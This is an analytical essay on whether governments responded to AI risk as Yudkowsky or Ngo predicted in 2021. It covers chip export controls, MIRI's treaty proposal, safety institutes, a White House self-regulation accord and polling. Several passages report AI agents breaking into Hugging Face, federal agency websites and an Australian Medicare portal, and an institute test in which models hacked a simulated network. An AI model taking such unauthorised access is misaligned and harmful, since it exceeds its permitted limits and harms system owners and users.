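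The gap in total production is similar. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimated that Huawei produces roughly a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia, and thought it unlikely to catch up by 2030 because the controls limit its best ways of expanding. Huawei is limited to an older generation of manufacturing and is short of the fast memory that AI chips need. The research group Epoch AI calculated that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia. This fits Shulman's guess that copying the supply chain would take more than two years. It also suggests that keeping the lead takes much less than a war effort, since the United States has kept it without threatening an ally with force.

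But the controls have been much less effective at keeping China from building good models. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, draws on reporting by The Information to describe how Chinese companies got around them by buying smuggled Nvidia chips, renting Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, and training their models on the output of American ones. Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, got the vast majority of its Nvidia computing power from data centres outside China and relied on it to train its Kimi K3 model. Researchers at DeepSeek, another Chinese company, estimated in October 2026 that the best American models were only about three to six months ahead.

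Renting foreign computing power was legal, and China did it on a very large scale. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade report based on the South China Morning Post, put China's remote access to foreign computing in 2026 at the equivalent of a million H100s, about twelve times Huawei's site. The American government did not start requiring licences for chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies until 19 November 2026, four years after the first controls. The same rule added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, through which the government feared chips were reaching China.

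The American government has also loosened the controls for the sake of trade. After a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, President Trump said approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip for training and running AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warned that three million of these chips would give China more computing power than it could make itself until at least 2028 or 2029. The government eased its licensing in January 2026, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive. According to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October and then stopped without saying why.

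The allies' reaction to chip controls supports Yudkowsky most. In January 2025 the departing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. Industry, partners and allies protested, and by May the Trump administration had announced that it would not enforce the rule. Controls aimed at one rival have lasted four years, but this rule, the only attempt to extend them to nearly every country, lasted less than five months. Controls that broad are closer to what Ngo's first measure requires, and the rule failed even though it asked allies for far less than closing their chip factories.

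### The treaty that MIRI proposes

Yudkowsky now publicly argues for the kind of response he thought in 2021 would never come. In their book, he and Soares call for an international ban on developing superintelligence. A critical review, Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, quotes their view that a coalition should be ready to destroy rogue data centres by "cyberattacks or sabotage or conventional airstrikes", even at the risk of nuclear war. A draft treaty accompanying the book sets out the proposal in articles. MIRI's governance researchers published a revised version in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes and defends that version.

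The agreement would limit training by the number of arithmetic operations it uses. Anyone could train a model with fewer than 10^22 operations. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would need approval and supervision, and above 10^24 training would be illegal. By 2025 developers had already trained about thirty models with more than ten times that upper limit, starting with GPT-4. People could keep using existing models.

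To enforce the limit, governments would find the world's AI chips and move every cluster larger than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into monitored facilities. They would also track new chips from the factory onwards. This policy applies Shulman's argument, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) names the same weak points in the supply chain: Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and ASML supplies the machines to make them.

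Controlling chips is not enough, as Yudkowsky pointed out in 2021, because if researchers keep finding better algorithms, the same hardware will produce more and more capable AI. Ngo had cited an OpenAI estimate of a 44-fold improvement in seven years. Yudkowsky thought great powers with full control of the chips might cope with that, as long as AGI was otherwise as manageable as nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues assume faster progress, with the computing needed for a given level of ability falling to a third every year. After seven years, it would be about 2,000 times smaller, and ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous. Their agreement therefore also bans some research into AI algorithms and chips. They think this is practical because only thousands, or tens of thousands, of people have the skills for such work.

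The United States and China would run the agreement through a council that decides unanimously. The draft published with the book had a council of fifteen states that mostly decided by majority vote. The later version therefore needs fewer governments to agree on each decision, but it gives both powers a veto. Other countries would have to join eventually. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement would probably gain a couple of years.

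MIRI takes its methods from treaties with inspections, including the chemical weapons convention and the Soviet-American agreements on nuclear missiles. Any member could ask for an inspection at short notice, and American and Chinese intelligence agencies would check compliance independently. If a state or company tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, carry out limited cyber or military attacks. A country could leave after giving twelve months' notice, during which the others could make sure it did not keep the means to build superintelligence.

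Ngo's scale does not fit this proposal well, because it measures effort partly in dollars and workers, and the treaty would need far fewer of either than Apollo did. The treaty would instead require the two leading powers to give up a valuable technology, possibly for decades, and be willing to use force against anyone who does not. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this would hurt industry and financial markets, end the American lead and create some risk of authoritarian abuse. They think that racing towards superintelligence is worse, and that even a 10% chance of extinction should persuade governments.

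They also say that the political will does not exist. MIRI answers that many policies lack political will until it suddenly appears, and suggests that a near miss or a surge of public support could create it. In the meantime, it proposes to start small. The two countries would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and each would begin to track its own chips. Later they would set up secure lines between senior officials and warn each other of major training runs. Only then would they negotiate verifiable limits.

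## What governments have done about AI since 2021

In 2021 Yudkowsky expected governments to manage, at most, a high-level talk between two cabinet officials before a disaster. They did more than that on 1 November 2023, when 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in England and signed a declaration that the most capable AI models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain and the United States announced institutes to test such models. Two days before the meeting, President Biden had ordered companies training the largest models to share their safety test results with the government.

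President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has held up better. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, and the EU can fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the act's rules on high-risk uses such as hiring from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state.

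These actions refute a prediction that governments would not react at all. It is harder to tell whether they refute Yudkowsky's prediction that governments would deal with AI no more effectively than they had dealt with pandemics before 2020. Preparations for a disaster can look good until the disaster comes. In October 2019, months before the COVID-19 pandemic, the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first and Britain second in readiness for epidemics.

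### The size of the effort

Ngo thought efforts to reduce AI risk would likely match the fight against COVID. Government spending on AI safety has been far smaller. Britain gave the taskforce that became its AI safety institute £100 million in 2023, and Congress allowed the American institute up to $10 million for 2024. Together that is less than half a percent of the $31.9 billion that the United States spent on mRNA vaccines alone. The space station, which Ngo ranked only one step above nuclear non-proliferation, cost the United States more than five hundred times as much as the two AI sums combined. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (November 2026) described the American institute as "tiny".

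Ngo's forecast has not come true so far, but nothing has ruled it out, and two things count in his favour. The forecast covered wider society as well as governments, so it includes what companies spend on safety and what they give up for it. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of its latest model over safety concerns, which must have cost it a lot of money. Ngo also set no date. Most of the money for COVID came after people had started dying, and a 2019 forecast that governments would spend trillions of dollars on a pandemic would have looked absurd until March 2020.

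### Testing models

The institutes' technical work is the best evidence that governments can deal with AI competently. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the American institute had found two security flaws in its ChatGPT Agent, which together could have let an attacker take over a user's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. On 1 December 2026 the British institute, now called the AI Security Institute, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. It had tested the two OpenAI models on its hardest simulated company network, with their safeguards switched off and nobody defending the network. Both models broke in on every completed run. The institute disclosed that a setup error had given them extra access at the start.

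Unlike in February 2020, when tests were blocked, a government body measured a danger directly and published the result, including the flaw in its own experiment. But measuring a danger is much easier than stopping anyone, and the institute cannot forbid a company from releasing a model.

The American institute has fared worse. The government has renamed it twice, and it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department. By November 2026 it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the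 national cyber director, whom the commerce secretary had invited six months earlier to help run the centre. A White House official spoke of coordination problems. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) carried a report that staff were already answering informally to a White House office, which raised doubts about the centre's independence.

A central team near the president could act faster than a small office in the Commerce Department, which may be the intention. But outsiders can't check the work of a testing body that publishes nothing, and the centre stopped publishing in the same months that AI agents began breaking into other people's systems. Of everything the American government did in 2026, this comes closest to fitting Yudkowsky's rule that governments do exactly the wrong thing.

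### The United States in September 2026

At the United Nations on 22 September, Trump rejected global control of AI, promised to encourage the technology, and said the United States was winning the AI race by a wide margin (Stan, 2026, *Trump tells the UN that AI is now ‘super intelligence’*). Days earlier Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had told senators that Congress had about a year to act.

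A week later Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". He had told the UN that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. According to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026), the order covers letters, websites and policy documents but exempts existing rules, contracts and grants. The legal definition stays the same, but Kratsios had 60 days to draft a new one for Congress. The only consultation the order cites is a poll of Trump's social media followers, in which 65% preferred "super intelligence" to "superior intelligence".

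Nobody in 2021 could have predicted this order, so it might seem to be one of the unpredictable, specific blunders Yudkowsky described, though the harm is probably small. It does make a law or treaty restricting superintelligence harder to write, because official American documents now apply the term even to a customer-service chatbot. The text would first have to specify which kind it covers.

The accord signed on the same day matters more. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as a one-page pact that makes self-regulation Washington's answer to the worst run of AI safety failures so far. Trump signed it with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder came to the White House lunch, but neither company signed.

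Each company promised internal controls on its models, a team to monitor them, an outside auditor to judge whether the controls work, and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. The controls are supposed to track a model's capabilities and alignment and keep it from hacking into other systems. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) points out that companies were already doing some of this or had promised to.

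Nothing compels the developers to keep these promises. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball found in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House had announced no means of enforcing it. According to the text, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time.

The administration followed up through its AI task force, which adopted a charter in October, according to Gold (2026) in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. On 3 December the task force, chaired by the director of national intelligence, met the six companies and agreed deadlines with them. By 31 December 2026 each company is to have a monitoring team and an external auditor, and to have announced a timetable for its technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. The companies promise only that they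 "will aim" to convene board committees by the same day, according to the Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The promises remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Still, in February 2027 anyone will be able to ask which companies hired an auditor, a question the September text gave no basis for asking.

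Trump and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, gave several reasons for going no further:

- AI will be "bigger than the industrial revolution", Trump said, and the country should not stifle a technology in which it is "leading by a lot".
- He also said that the models are very complex, so it is hard for outsiders to get into them, and that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would catch people who misuse them.
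- Johnson, speaking for Congress and not the administration, said that technical progress had made an earlier congressional report on AI obsolete and that consensus on legislation was elusive.

The race argument is weaker if the lead is as long as Trump says, since a country far ahead can slow down with the least risk, and stronger if DeepSeek's researchers are right that the lead is only three to six months. The complexity argument applies just as much to the auditors the accord relies on. Catching people who misuse AI does not help when no person intended the break-in. Johnson makes the best point of the three, but it is also alarming, because it implies that Congress works more slowly than the technology changes.

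Experts disagreed about the accord. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that it balanced innovation with regulation. His colleague Robin Jia doubted that self-policing deserved so much faith. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and the industry's best-known advocate of slowing down, signed it and called it "a start".

I think all this is an underreaction. Trump sensibly asked for outside audits and board oversight, but let the companies decide whether to provide them.

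### From incident to response

The accord was a response to warning signs. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a widely used site for sharing AI models. By late September OpenAI had admitted that its agents had also reached the websites of three American federal agencies and tried to get into an Australian government site, according to AFP's *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* (2026). Scripps News' *Trump downplays need for AI guardrails as industry leaders call for regulation* (2026) reported that on 14 September Trump was still playing down the need for guardrails while industry leaders asked for them. He signed the accord fifteen days later. So the incidents moved him, though he was still promising not to support guardrails on the morning of the signing.

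In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, but the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister then called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". By November the government was planning tougher rules, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government reacted within weeks of finding out, but for the three months before that, only the company could have acted. A duty to report incidents would close that gap if it covered a wide enough range of incidents. California's reporting requirement mostly concerns death, injury and catastrophic risk, so it might not cover a breach like this one.

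The rise in cyberattacks that autumn was a different sort of warning, because people were behind it and AI only made the attacks faster and cheaper. On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of unauthorised access in the first sixteen days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-assisted campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure since at least October.

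Governments responded mostly with warnings and advice. The British centre also said that ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen, and if so, advice was a reasonable first step. The response to these attacks is therefore little evidence of how governments would respond to an AI system that nobody was directing.

The Hugging Face break-in also led to a class action against OpenAI in California. Duball reports that the plaintiffs cite SB 53, among other laws, to argue that the company cannot excuse itself by saying the agent acted on its own. If they win, a state law could constrain OpenAI more than the accord does.

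### What governments have proposed

Politicians have proposed stronger measures. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems showing certain precursor traits, and pause the development of advanced AI. Congress has not passed it. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He wants to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. A British AI bill would come later.

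China's planning agency said on 3 November that the country would speed up AI legislation. That month the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, ran an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

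During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the American and Chinese governments agreed to create a channel for handling AI incidents. It resembles the hotline that Yudkowsky doubted rival powers could still set up, though it falls far short of the deep cooperation he ruled out. Trump played it down within days, saying, "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading." Burnham's compact would be harder to achieve, since most of the leading developers are American and Trump has already told the UN that he rejects global control.

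### Public and elite opinion

Yudkowsky also said in 2021 that a vast shift of opinion against AI would not happen, but something close to one has happened among the American public. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to about half by 2025. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64%, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll the month before, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

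Telling a pollster that one is somewhat concerned takes little effort, and much of the hostility to AI has causes unrelated to alignment. AFP describes voters who fear losing their jobs, and NPR reports bipartisan local opposition to data centres. Trump responded to that opposition separately, announcing that the companies would increase their support for local schools or take steps to reduce energy costs. People who dislike AI for these reasons might be satisfied by cheaper electricity and have no view on alignment.

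Elite opinion has split. Burnham, Sanders and several heads of AI companies now say in public what only a small circle said in 2021, but the people who decide American policy mostly do not. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the accord as a success and described the companies as "accepting responsibility" for safety. So Yudkowsky was wrong about the public but has been closer to right about the officials whose decisions matter most.

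The sequence of events so far is much closer to what Ngo expected. Waymo now sells driverless taxi rides in several American cities, although Yudkowsky had thought AGI might kill everyone before self-driving cars went on sale. ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and had 800 million weekly users within three years. Four years of capable, widely used AI have brought alarming incidents but no catastrophe, and voters and some governments have begun to take the danger seriously. This does not show that the sequence will end well, because Yudkowsky's argument concerns systems more capable than any that companies have released.

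### What the two men have said since

Yudkowsky has grown somewhat more hopeful about people outside the industry. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, published in *Time* in March 2023, he wrote that, according to friends, people who first hear that AGI might cause extinction say maybe we should not build it. He found this reaction saner than anything he had heard from the industry in twenty years, and it gave him a little hope. He did not think governments were acting on it, and he called for a worldwide halt to large training runs. In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would prioritize policy and public communication over alignment research. In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares cite the avoidance of nuclear war as a reason to think that governments can still rise to a danger of this size. In 2021 Yudkowsky had treated the same history as the most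 governments could achieve, and thought they could probably no longer match it.

Ngo left OpenAI in November 2024 and has since written more about politics in general than about particular AI laws. In *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking* (2025), he argued that people working on AI safety have to think much harder about how politics and institutions work.
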